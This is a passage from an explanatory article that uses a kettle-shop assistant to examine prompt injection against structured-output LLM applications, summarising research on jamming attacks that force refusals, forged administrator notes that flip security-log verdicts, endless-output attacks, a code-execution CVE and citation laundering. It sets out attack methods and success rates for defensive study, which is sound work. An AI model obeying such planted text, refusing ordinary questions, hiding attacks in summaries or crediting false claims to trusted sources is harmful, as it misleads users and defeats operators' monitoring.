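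Replies also fail to parse when nobody is attacking. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models ordinary questions and put the required schema in the prompt. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. The failure rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced most of the failures.

The most common problem was that the model wrapped its JSON in the marks that chat windows use to display a block of code. The parser couldn't read these marks, though a program can easily strip them. Haiku added them in all 475 of its first attempts. After the marks were stripped, only 48% of the wrapped replies were valid, and nearly all the others contained a text that was too long.

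Verma's program returned the error message to the model and allowed three retries. Most runs recovered through these retries, and 948 of 973 finished. Haiku averaged 9.4 attempts per finished run, although three would have been enough if each had succeeded. This was partly because 354 of the 1,101 retry messages reported only a parsing error when the JSON inside the marks also broke another rule. Haiku ran out of retries 24 times, and each time its first reply already contained the overlong field that made the last one fail.

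Verma suggests checking the stripped reply before writing the retry message, but didn't test whether this helps. The study also didn't use the software that providers offer for enforcing a schema, so its failure rates don't apply to applications that do.

### Another kind of text

The "summary" field accepts any text. If page 4 makes the assistant fill it with a sea story, the reply still parses, and the app displays the story. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a summariser returns unrelated program code. The shopper will notice at once, so the main harm to the shop is embarrassment.

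Many early experiments measured this kind of failure because it is easy to recognise. Liu and colleagues tested 49 pairings of tasks, and in 42 of them the attacker's task differed from the real one. Their averages therefore mostly reflect cases such as a summariser returning a spam label.

*Maatphor*, a Microsoft paper by Salem, Paverd and Köpf (2023), presents a tool that helps defenders test whether reworded versions of a known injection still work. In one of its three tests, the injection was meant to change the style of the output, for example by making the model talk like a pirate. Starting from injections that never worked, the tool found versions with a success rate of at least 60% within 40 rounds. It normally tried each version only five times, so 60% could mean three successes. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old.

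The tool's method for recognising success is more useful today. A list of forbidden words can't define a style, so Salem and colleagues collected replies from normal and attacked runs and converted each one to a list of numbers. For a new reply, the program finds the $k$ most similar examples and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ examples that came from attacked runs}}{k}$$

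If four of the five nearest examples came from attacked runs, the score is 0.8. An operator could run the same check on the kettle assistant's summaries, but it makes mistakes. One reply announced a summary of a file and then didn't give one, which the check could count as a successful attack. Word matching can also be wrong, since a model that declines to talk like a pirate may mention pirates.

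Planted text could also make the assistant answer in German. The JSON would be valid, but an English-speaking shopper couldn't read the summary. The same thing could happen by accident if the Corvo's product page were in German.

### Refusals and empty answers

Corvo's maker would have a good reason to stop the assistant from answering whether the lid leaks. If the assistant replies that it has too little information, a shopper can't check whether that's true, and she has seen chatbots give this answer before.

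*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this jamming. In its experiments, the attacker could add one document to a collection but couldn't change the others. The document repeated the user's question, so the retriever selected it more than 97% of the time. The rest of the document was either an instruction to refuse or a string that a program had optimised until the system's replies resembled a refusal.

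The experiment used six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and 100 questions from each of two collections. Each model received five documents per question. Shafran and colleagues counted a question as jammed only if the system answered it without the planted document and failed to answer it with the document. The optimised string jammed between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model, the collection and the type of refusal. An instruction to claim a lack of information jammed 31% of questions in one setting and 90% in another.

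These strings worked much less well on models the attacker hadn't optimised them for. On larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they jammed at most 13% of questions. Shafran and colleagues also optimised strings directly against three commercial models. Those strings jammed one to three of the ten questions tested on each model, but ten questions are too few for a reliable rate.

When the system retrieved ten documents instead of three, the additional benign documents reduced the jamming rate from 72% to 26% on Vicuna-7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama-2-7B.

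Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, repeated the attack on newer models and compared it with others, including a new one they designed. The documents in their new attack make a harmless question look risky to answer, for instance by describing a court order that forbids disclosure, and the model refuses because of its safety training. Because these documents contain no instructions, the attack isn't prompt injection by Liu and colleagues' definition. The table gives results for GPT-5.2 on one of the three question collections. The fourth column is the third divided by the second, which assumes that documents the retriever missed caused no refusals.

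| Planted document | Retrieved | Refused | Refused, if retrieved | Refused, with an injection filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues' optimised string | 96% | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| A dangerous request for the model to reject | 94% | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| An order to refuse, inside a safety warning | 36% | 25% | 69% | 0% |
| A false risk, with no order | 82% | 76% | 93% | 73% |

The safety warning looks weak in the third column only because the retriever rarely selected it. GPT-5.2 usually refused when it received the warning. On another collection, where the retriever always found the warning, it caused refusals in 88% of cases. So a current model can still obey an order to refuse if the order looks like a reason for caution.

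The filter, which screened new documents before they entered the collection, stopped both attacks that contained instructions but hardly affected the false-risk attack. GPT-5.2 wrote the false-risk documents, judged the refusals and was also one of the targets, so its own result may be unusual. But the attack also succeeded on the other eight models, with refusal rates of 62% to 81% on the same collection.

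Safety training may increase the risk of jamming. Shafran and colleagues point out that Llama-2-7B scored best of three small models on a trustworthiness benchmark and was the easiest to jam. Three models are very weak evidence for a trend, but the success of the attack that claims a false risk supports this explanation.

Planted documents can make a model avoid answering without openly refusing. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), they produced fluent replies that committed to nothing. In the kettle shop, such a summary might be "Reports on the Corvo's lid differ, and much depends on how it is used." The paper reports success rates above 79%, with outright refusals in fewer than 15% of cases. A filter that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" would miss nearly all of these replies.

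How a refusal affects the app depends on where the model puts it. If the model returns a plain sentence instead of JSON, the parser fails and the program wastes its retries. If the model puts the refusal in the "summary" field, the app accepts it without logging an error, and the shop pays for a reply that doesn't answer the request.

### Endless and garbled output

A model ends its reply by writing a special token. If planted text asks for endless repetition, that token may stay improbable, and the model then keeps writing until the reply reaches a length limit or the program times out. Requests for meaningless output appear on the public web.

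The normal kettle reply is about 80 tokens long. With the 4,096-token limit that Verma used for the Anthropic models, an endless reply costs about 51 times as much to generate. The limit also cuts off the closing brace, so the reply doesn't parse, and the program may retry. Four such replies cost about 205 times as much as one normal reply, and the shopper has to wait for all of them. Verma set no limit for the OpenAI models, which is reasonable in an experiment but unwise in an application that reads strangers' pages.

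Short garbage costs less but can reach more people. A summary of random syllables is a valid string, so the app accepts it. If the shop stores summaries and shows them to other customers, hundreds of them could see one bad reply.

### How constrained decoding works

So far, the schema has only been a request in the prompt. With constrained decoding, software enforces it while the model writes. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode that does this. The provider first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for working out which tokens could come next at any point in the reply. The software then does the following for each token:

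1. The model computes a probability $p(v)$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software finds the set $A$ of allowed tokens, after which the reply could still become a valid object.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token from the result, adds it to the reply, and moves to the next position in the grammar.

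Steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} & \text{if } v \in A \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The grammar can allow only an opening brace at the start of the reply, which rules out the greeting that broke the parser. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) found that constrained decoding can also speed up generation by 50%. When the grammar leaves only one possible continuation, such as a field name, the software can fill it in without running the model.

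Now suppose the schema allows only "Arden", "Brisk" or "Corvo" in "pick", and treat each name as one token. Because of the planted text on page 4, the model gives Corvo a probability of 0.60, Arden 0.06 and Brisk 0.04. The other 0.30 goes to the beginning of a warning that page 4 contains instructions. The warning isn't an allowed value, so the software removes it, and the Corvo's probability becomes

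$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.06 + 0.04} \approx 0.86$$

The constraint has raised the chance of a Corvo pick from 60% to 86%. The Corvo is still ten times as likely as the Arden, because the software divides both probabilities by the same number. A list of allowed values therefore doesn't weaken the planted text's effect on how likely one allowed value is compared with another.

The software also checks only whether a valid ending exists, not whether the model is likely to write it. Suppose the model writes one letter at a time and, without constraints, would write "Cannot decide" with probability 0.5, "Arden" with 0.3, "Corvo" with 0.1 and "Brisk" with 0.1. Its first letter is C with probability 0.6, and the software allows C because "Corvo" starts with it. The software then rules out "a" as the second letter, which leaves only "Corvo". The model therefore picks the Corvo in 60% of replies, although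 the Corvo makes up only 20% of the valid answers it would give without constraints (0.1 out of 0.5). This can happen without an attacker, though the effect should normally be smaller because real tokens are usually longer than one letter.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by adding "none" to the list, which gives the model a valid output when it can't select another option. An attacker can then try to force "none", but an app can handle that more safely than a made-up recommendation.

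### A forced "Corvo" passes every check

Corvo's maker doesn't need to break the format. If the planted text makes the model choose "Corvo", the reply still parses, has all its fields, and uses a value on the list. The summary is in English and short enough. The app accepts the reply on the first attempt and shows the button.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested a similar situation in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. Companies use language models to sort security logs, which record requests to their computers. Attackers write some of the text in these logs, such as the web addresses they request. Pandey and Bhujang created 120 log entries that showed attacks, added planted text to each, and had GPT-4o mini label them, for instance as benign, suspicious or malicious.

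| Planted text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Fields marked, output restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged note from an administrator | 68% | 15% | 33% |
| Forged end of the log, with a verdict | 17% | 17% | 16% |

Each percentage is the share of attacks that the model labelled benign. The order to ignore instructions never worked, which suggests that the model would also have recognised the attacks without planted text. The administrator's note therefore probably caused the 68% result.

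The note worked about twice as often with restricted output as with marked fields alone. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to forged authority tipping a model towards "benign" more easily when it has few options. Renormalisation could cause such a rise, as in the kettle example, but not here, because the software restricted the output only after the model had written it. Chance is also unlikely, with 120 entries per condition. The experiment doesn't show what caused the rise, and it covered only one old model and artificial logs.

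Restricting the output worked better for summaries. With no defence, the forged end of the log made 96% of summaries omit the attack, play it down or call it harmless. The rate was 75% when the fields were marked as untrusted, and fell to 38% when the model also had to use a template. None of the misleading summaries produced without a defence contained an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor that searched for the label would have found nothing.

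Newer models vary widely in how easily an instruction sways their choice between fixed options. *OI-Bench* (2026) tested this with directives that appealed to social pressure, promised a bonus, made a threat or gave an instruction. On one set of questions, the directives succeeded 2% to 3% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, 3% to 21% with DeepSeek V3.2, and 5% to 26% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Threats worked best on DeepSeek and Gemini. Gemini's accuracy fell from 77% to 58% when the question came with a threat. A wrong option fits the required format as well as the right one does.

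One proposed defence is to change the labels. In *Semantics as a Shield*, Li and Shan (2025) had models sort film reviews into "cat" and "dog" instead of "positive" and "negative", then translated the answers back. With these labels, a planted request for "positive" no longer names a valid answer. They tested eight alternative pairs of labels, and in seven of nine model configurations at least one pair gave better accuracy under attack than the standard labels.

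This is less impressive than it sounds, because one of eight pairs may do better by luck, and Li and Shan identified the best pair only after seeing the results. They also lacked matching results for clean reviews, so they can't tell whether a new label made the attack less effective or simply suited the model better. In the kettle shop, the developer could have the assistant answer "1", "2" or "3", but would still have to tell it which number stands for the Corvo, so planted text that praises the Corvo would work as before.

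### What a schema guarantees

If the model finishes its reply under constrained decoding, and the software supports every rule in the schema, the reply will parse and have the required fields with the right types. Any field restricted to a fixed list of values will contain one of them. *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* describes this as 100% consistency with the format. But a reply that reaches its length limit can end in the middle of an object.

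*ExtractBench* reports that each provider's structured output mode supports only part of the standard schema language, and that using a mode can lower accuracy even when it accepts the schema. Without the constraint, a model that struggles with one part can leave it out and get the rest right. With a 369-field schema for companies' financial reports, none of the outputs was valid, with or without constrained decoding.

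A developer can also restrict numbers to a range. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the example of an answer that must be a whole number between 0 and 9,999,999,999. A tighter range excludes more mistakes. If the kettle reply had a price field limited to values between £20 and £200, the assistant couldn't report that the Corvo costs £4, but it could report £45 when the real price is £95.

Rules that compare fields are harder to enforce during generation. Verma notes that the standard schema language can't express many of the checks developers write in code, such as whether two fields agree. The kettle summary could describe the Arden as the quietest and best while the "pick" field contained "Corvo", and the output would still be valid under the schema.

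A schema can't establish that the Corvo is a good kettle, because it describes only the form of an answer, and the false pick has the same form as an honest one.

### When a program runs the reply

A valid reply can do much more harm if a program executes it. Vanna.AI is a software library that lets people question a database in ordinary English. Its model wrote a database query and then Python code to chart the results, and the library ran that code automatically. In 2024, security researchers showed that an attacker could type a question containing an injection that made the model write different Python code, which ran commands of the attacker's choice on the computer hosting the application. The vulnerability is listed publicly as CVE-2024-5565.

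The model still only wrote text, but the application was no longer text-only. Schema validation wouldn't have helped, because harmful code and charting code are both valid strings. A safer design would have the model choose a chart type from a fixed list and leave the drawing to the developer's code, so that an attacker could only change the chart type.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary error

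The cheapest checks are a parser, a list of allowed values and a limit on the length of each field. They catch every reply that breaks their rules, but the alarm doesn't reveal the cause. It helps to record which rule failed. In Verma's tests without attackers, code-block marks accounted for 60.5% of failures and overlong text for 23.4%. Only eight failures in 1,126 involved a value outside a fixed list, so a "pick" of "Kettle King" would deserve a closer look than a stray code-block mark. (Corvo's maker would hardly plant a request for "Kettle King", of course.)

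Truncation is also easy to identify, because providers usually report whether the model stopped by itself or reached the limit. A truncated reply may only mean that the developer set the limit too low, but if a normal summary takes 80 tokens and the truncated one took 4,096, the operator should read it.

A language identifier estimates which language a text is in, mostly from its letter sequences. It works well on a 30-word summary but badly on a single word. It can't determine the language of "pick" when the value is "Corvo", because that name is the same in English and German.

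Recognising refusals is harder. Shafran and colleagues searched replies for "I don't know" and also asked GPT-4 Turbo whether each reply answered the question. They found that comparing replies by meaning didn't separate refusals from answers. One long refusal about a television series had a similarity of 0.78 to the real answer and only 0.34 to the target refusal, probably because it kept mentioning the series. Detecting vague replies requires a stricter test. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues had a model score whether each reply solved the user's problem, how specific its facts were, and how much of it was padding. They built this score to guide their attack, but an operator could use it to flag vague replies.

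Many refusals have causes other than prompt injection. The retrieved pages may not contain the answer, in which case a refusal is correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where the television series Sex and the City is set because the question triggered a filter for explicit content. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B refused more harmless questions when the retrieved documents included harmful text. Placing one harmful document between two harmless ones doubled the refusal rate.

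Repeated failure is not necessarily good evidence of an attack, because innocent failures also repeat. When Haiku used up its retries in Verma's tests, the same field was too long in every attempt, and no attacker was involved. If a model fails by chance in one attempt in twenty, four failures in a row should happen about six times in a million ($0.05^4$), but only if the failures are independent.

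Removing each page in turn, as in the search for product promotion, gives better evidence. If the assistant fails whenever page 4 is present and works when it is absent, page 4 is the cause, although it may be very long or set off a safety filter rather than contain an injection. The shop can then answer the shopper from the other four pages while someone reads page 4.

A false "Corvo" triggers none of this, because nothing fails. The operator can still check whether "pick" matches the summary. If the planted text changed only the pick, the summary may still recommend the Arden and mention the leaking lid. If it changed both, the fields agree, and the operator needs the paired runs that detect product promotion.

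## Citation misattribution: how a model comes to credit the wrong source

The "sources" field in the kettle assistant's reply can be wrong even when the reply matches its schema. If the assistant writes that the Corvo was the quietest in a magazine test and lists page 1, the app will link the claim to a magazine that found the Arden quietest. The link also makes the claim look more reliable.

Few shoppers would follow the link, so for most of them the citation would only be a reason to trust the summary. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which only 1% of people who saw an AI summary clicked on a source it cited.

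### How a citation is made

Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, divides the making of a citation into retrieval, generation and verification.

Retrieval determines which pages the model can cite, so if the retriever misses the magazine's test, the assistant can't honestly cite it. Even pages that reach the model may go uncited, as 43% of relevant pages did in Tian and colleagues' experiments. They also compared 949 pairs of pages, each with a cited and an uncited page retrieved for the same question. In 65.5% of the pairs, the uncited page didn't properly address the question, and in 23.6% the engine had trouble fetching the page or extracting its text. They attribute another 5.5% to causes outside the page, such as a model's preference for a site like Wikipedia over a lesser-known one with the same facts.

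In the most common design, the model generates the citation marker as an ordinary token. Write $q$ for the shopper's question, $d_1, \dots, d_5$ for the pages and $s$ for the summary that the model has just written. The model then outputs the marker $c$ with probability

$$\Pr[c \mid q, d_1, \dots, d_5, s]$$

The probability of a citation token, like that of any other token, depends on the whole input, including the order of the pages and any markers inside them. Nothing in that probability identifies the page from which the model took $s$.

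Other applications add citations after the model has written its answer, and some don't search for supporting documents until then. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design because they can't reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

Some applications then verify the citation, usually by checking whether the cited page entails the claim. Others replace the citation with whichever retrieved page most resembles the claim. Guo points out that this replacement can put a respectable citation on an answer that an attacker still controls.

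### Citing a page the model did not use

Wallat and colleagues distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the page supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the page was among those retrieved and influenced the statement. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model learned the answer in training. It writes "Berlin" and then cites a retrieved page that supports this. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the model would have written the same answer without the page. If it instead cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is neither correct nor faithful. Wallat and colleagues call both cases post-rationalisation.

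Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that adding a few words to a passage can make a model cite the wrong source. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, five passages per question and had it cite one after every sentence. When they asked who played the Joker in a Batman film, it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer to the end of another passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

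The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The originally cited passage was still in the input every time, and it was much better evidence, even if the four words made the cartoon passage slightly relevant and the model treated it as weak evidence.

Wallat and colleagues, who devised this test, reported that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised, but they didn't subtract the citations that would have occurred anyway. Subtracting them can change the result a great deal. In one variant, Khan and Bhuyan added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited the passage in 79% to 90% of cases with the added words, compared with all cases without them.

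A label on a document can also change how often a model cites it. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) told three models whether a human or a language model had written each document, sometimes falsely. Each question had one document that contained the answer. In one test, Llama 3 cited this document for 69.6% of questions when it was labelled as machine-written and the others as human-written. Swapping the labels without changing the texts raised the rate to 77.6%. GPT-4's rate rose from 70.6% to 74.0%. The labels affected the answers less than the citations, changing the share of correct answers by only 2.4 percentage points on Llama 3 and one on GPT-4.

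All three models favoured documents with a human label, by margins that depended on the model and the questions. The models are now old, and newer ones could easily differ. The experimenters also put the labels into the prompt themselves, whereas a human name at the top of a web page is part of the page's own text, so it might carry less weight.

### Types of citation manipulation

Nobody was trying to deceive the reader in these experiments. Deliberate manipulation has its own entry, *Citations* (AML.T0067.000), in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry describes attackers who alter the citations in a response to make it look trustworthy. It names three variants: a wrong citation, an invented one, and a correct citation to data that the attacker supplied. Guo lists authority bias, a model's tendency to credit whatever looks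 authoritative, as a fourth variant in the entry, but MITRE's definition doesn't mention it. An attacker can exploit this bias by imitating an expert.

| Type | Kettle example | What the shopper finds if she checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The summary credits a noise survey that nobody carried out | Nothing |
| Substituted citation | The reply credits page 1 with a claim found only on page 4 | A test that the Arden won |
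| Poisoned source, cited faithfully | The reply credits page 4 with page 4's own false claim | The false claim |
| Authority bias | The reply relies on a review on page 5 signed by a supposed acoustics engineer | The claim, beside a title that nobody verified |

A list of permitted page numbers prevents fabricated citations in the "sources" field, but not in the text of the summary. It does nothing against the other types. When the application cites a poisoned source faithfully, the citation is accurate and the problem is the page's content. A careful shopper can at least see that the claim comes from the Corvo's manufacturer.

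*Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* (Zenity Labs, March 2025) explains that the entry came from Zenity, a security company. In the accompanying case study, an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for a supplier's bank details. Copilot returns the attacker's account number while citing a reputable file, and the employee pays the attacker. Zenity Labs gives no success rate, so the case shows only that Copilot can pair a false answer with a reputable citation.

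In MITRE ATLAS, *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* covers citations along with links, suggested follow-up actions and information about retrieved documents. People use all of these to judge whether a reply is reliable, and in a text-only application the model may write them all.

### Taking credit and passing it on

Corvo's maker could plant an instruction on page 4 that tells the assistant to cite page 4. If this works, the shopper's app might receive:

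```json
{
  "summary": "The Arden was the quietest in a magazine test. The Brisk costs less but makes more noise. Testers and buyers report leaks from the Corvo's lid.",
  "pick": "Arden",
  "sources": [1, 4, 5]
}
```

The summary is still accurate, but page 4 gets credit for information it didn't supply. The maker gains a link and perhaps a customer. Tian and colleagues mention an estimate that visitors from AI search are 23 times as likely to buy or sign up as visitors from ordinary search. Some of the hidden prompts Microsoft found went further and told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source.

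In citation laundering, the attacker gives the credit to someone else:

```json
{
  "summary": "The Corvo was the quietest kettle in a magazine test, and its lid did not leak.",
  "pick": "Corvo",
  "sources": [1]
}
```

Both claims come from page 4, which the reply doesn't mention. The shopper sees what looks like an independent magazine's recommendation of the Corvo. If she buys it and the lid leaks, she'll probably blame the magazine. In the first case, an operator who counts citations to each page might notice a sudden rise in links to page 4. In the second, the operator would see only that the assistant often cites a good magazine.

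### The CiteShade experiments

Guo tested whether laundering works when the attacker writes one of three sources and the other two are genuine evidence. The experiments used 100 questions from each of two datasets, MultiModalQA and HotpotQA. Most of the questions require facts from more than one document. For example, one asks which actor starred in several films, and identifies the last film only by another cast member. For each question, Guo chose a wrong answer and one of the genuine sources to be falsely cited for it. This trusted source supported the correct answer and was supposed to contain no evidence for the wrong one.

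In the main attack, the third source was a short encyclopaedia-style article that stated the wrong answer as fact. A language model wrote several versions, and Guo preferred one that had already misled a test model. The article ended with a sentence that credited the wrong answer to the trusted source. For comparison, another attack ordered the model to give the wrong answer and cite the trusted source.

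The table gives results for MultiModalQA. "Laundered" means that a reply contained the wrong answer and also cited the trusted source.

| Model | Trusted source cited, no attack | Trusted source cited, main attack | Wrong answer, main attack | Laundered, main attack | Laundered, direct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 0% | 48% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 25% | 68% | 13% | 13% |
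| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 69% | 85% | 64% | 84% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 33% | 88% | 27% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 18% | 80% | 9% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 33% | 91% | 30% | 32% |

Guo developed the articles on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the reference model. The model gave the chosen wrong answer to 1% of questions without an attack and 68% with one, although both genuine sources were still in its input. The laundering rate was 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 21% based on 100 questions.

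The reference model cited the trusted source in 25% of replies both with and without the attack. If the wrong answer and the citation had been independent, about 17% of replies ($0.68 \times 0.25$) would have contained both, slightly more than the 13% observed. The laundering on this model therefore looks mostly like a changed answer combined with the model's ordinary tendency to cite that source. That tendency was weaker, however, without the closing sentence and a favourable position for the trusted source. The article alone caused 55% wrong answers but only 1% laundering.

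The main attack clearly increased citations to the trusted source only on Gemma, where they rose from 36% to 69%. On three of the other models, such citations became rarer. Guo reports that when a model gave the wrong answer without citing the chosen source, it typically cited a genuine source that it would have cited anyway. If so, the laundering rate leaves out some false claims credited to the other genuine source, which would mislead a reader just as much.

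A direct order changed the answer less often than the main attack on most models, but the wrong answers it produced were more likely to cite the trusted source. On the reference model, it produced wrong answers to only 29% of questions, but 13 of those 29 answers (45%) cited the trusted source, compared with 13 of 68 (19%) in the main attack. The share was higher with the direct order on all five models that regularly cite. On Qwen3-8B, it was 90%, compared with 11% in the main attack. Gemma's 84% is the highest laundering rate in the experiments, though some of its replies repeated the planted order word for word, which would alert any reader.

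On HotpotQA, the main attack raised Gemma's laundering rate from 7% to 49%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 13% to 19%. One likely reason for Qwen3-8B's 13% rate without an attack is that Guo counted a reply as wrong if the chosen wrong answer appeared anywhere in it. Some questions have yes-or-no answers, and such short words easily appear in a reply. This method could also count a reply that rejects the wrong answer, but Guo checked 22 of the replies classed as laundering, and all of them asserted it.

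A stricter definition of laundering requires that the attacker's page influenced the answer more than any other source did. Only 5 of the reference model's 13 cases meet this definition.

### Position and the habit of citing

Without an attack, the reference model cited the first source in 6% of answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. The benchmark didn't count the third source as evidence, yet the model cited it more than three times as often as the first. When Guo moved the trusted source from first place to second, laundering under the direct order rose from 3% to 13%.

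That comparison doesn't isolate the effect on citations, because the move also put the attacker's source last, and wrong answers rose from 20% to 29%. But the share of wrong answers that credited the trusted source also rose, from 15% to 45%. In another test, Guo swapped the sources' labels without moving the texts. The model then cited the label S1 in 20% of replies and the text that originally had that label in 10%. It seems to have responded partly to the label itself.

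Under Guo's rules, the attacker can't reorder the sources, but the main results use the order that suits the attack. Guo replies that an attacker can influence the order indirectly, for instance by choosing which document to target. This may be true in some applications, but Corvo's maker can't move the magazine from page 1 to page 2, and a model like the reference model would rarely cite page 1.

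Guo concludes that vulnerability depends on how readily a model cites, not on its size. This is true at one extreme. Qwen2-VL-2B almost never cited anything in the expected format, so it couldn't launder a claim, but nobody could check its claims either. The other five models don't show this pattern. Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source in 60% of clean answers and laundered 9% of the time, while the figures for Gemma were 36% and 64%. Across these five models, the rank correlation between the two measures is zero on MultiModalQA and −0.2 on HotpotQA. Five models are too few to rule out a relationship, but these results don't support one.

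Changing the instructions given to a single model provides better evidence. When Guo told the reference model to cite a source for every claim, laundering under the direct order rose from 13% to 29%. More citations give the attacker more chances. But in the same instructions, Guo also told the model to report any conflict between sources and cite both sides. A reply that did so honestly would mention the wrong answer and cite the trusted source, so Guo's method might count it as laundered.

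### Whether laundering is prompt injection

The direct order is clearly prompt injection. The main attack contains only false statements and a false reference, with no instruction, so under Liu and colleagues' definition it is a forgery rather than an injection, like the fake invoice message that misled the email summariser. Zenity Labs also distinguishes the two. Its definition of RAG poisoning covers any malicious content placed where an application will retrieve it, and lists false information and prompt injections as separate examples.

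The closing sentence of Guo's article makes the classification harder because it refers to the trusted source by the label that the application gives it, such as S2. Visitors to the web page never see that label, so the sentence can only be meant for the model. One could call it an instruction in the form of a statement, since its purpose is to make the model repeat the label. But a newspaper that misquotes a scientific study also credits a false claim to a trusted source, and nobody would call that an injection. It is more useful to ask which defenses would work. Software that looks for commands would find none in the article, while an entailment check on the trusted source could reject the citation whether or not the page contained a command.

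The attacker also has to know the right label in advance. Guo fixed the order of the three sources, so the attack text could name the correct one. In the kettle shop, the code numbers the pages separately for each question, so the magazine might be page 1 for one shopper and page 3 for the next, and Corvo's maker would have to guess. A wrong guess might credit the claim to the Brisk's product page, which would look odd.

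### Which publishers AI search engines cite

Guo assumed that the model would receive the attacker's page, then tested that assumption separately in a collection of about 500 documents. The retriever ranked the encyclopaedia-style articles in its top five results 97% of the time, but one-sentence versions only 26% to 39% of the time. The articles competed with far fewer pages than they would on the web, so the 97% figure is weak evidence of how they would rank in public search engines.

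Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, studied public search. They wrote 20 questions about political positions and applied them to nine Japanese and five American parties, which made 280 questions. On 4 September 2025, they put each question five times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search, and collected 4,200 answers. They sorted the cited pages by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. The barrier is low for Reddit, X and personal blogs, where anyone can post, medium for news outlets and companies, and high for universities and government bodies. The researchers put the parties' own websites in separate groups.

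| Model | Party's own site, Japan | Party's own site, US | Low-barrier pages, Japan | Low-barrier pages, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 43.9% | 7.2% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.9% | 28.1% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 27.0% | 19.9% | 30.9% |

The percentages are shares of all citations, and a dash means the paper's text gives no figure. According to its summary, low-barrier pages account for about 30% of citations, but among the stated figures only Gemini's US result is close to that. In the US, Claude relied more on news outlets and companies (32.3%), and GPT-5 divided its other citations more evenly. The US results also varied by party. For the Libertarian and Constitution parties, more than 90% of GPT-5's citations went to the party's own site, while around 40% of the other two models' citations went to low-barrier pages.

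These figures describe opportunities for an attacker, not successful attacks. Mochizuki and colleagues planted nothing and didn't check whether the cited pages were true. They also compared each cited page with the answer, sentence by sentence, and found that low-barrier pages tended to resemble the answer less than other pages. This might mean that such pages have less influence, or that the models sometimes cite them for claims taken from elsewhere, and a measure of resemblance can't distinguish the two.

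The researchers suggest that citing more official sites would give attackers fewer opportunities, at least for questions about party policy. A party's website is a good source for what the party says it wants. A kettle's official site, however, belongs to the company with the strongest reason to lie about the product. The researchers acknowledge that answers about products should also draw on independent reviews.

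Making a page hard for outsiders to change doesn't prevent laundering either. Corvo's maker can't publish anything on the magazine's website, but it can try to get the magazine credited for a claim on page 4 if both pages are in the model's input. An engine that searches the open web will often put a university's page beside a personal blog, and a page that no outsider can alter may be the most convincing one to credit.

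## Checking whether a citation is honest

A shopper who opens page 1 and finds no praise for the Corvo knows the citation is false, but she can't tell whether an attacker planted it. AI search tools often cite the wrong page even when nobody has attacked them.

### How often citations are wrong without an attack

For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study run with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of them, such as a missing source or a claim that the cited page didn't support. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

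Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have raised these rates. When a Georgian broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site, then reported that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. A planted instruction could produce the same kind of false attribution.

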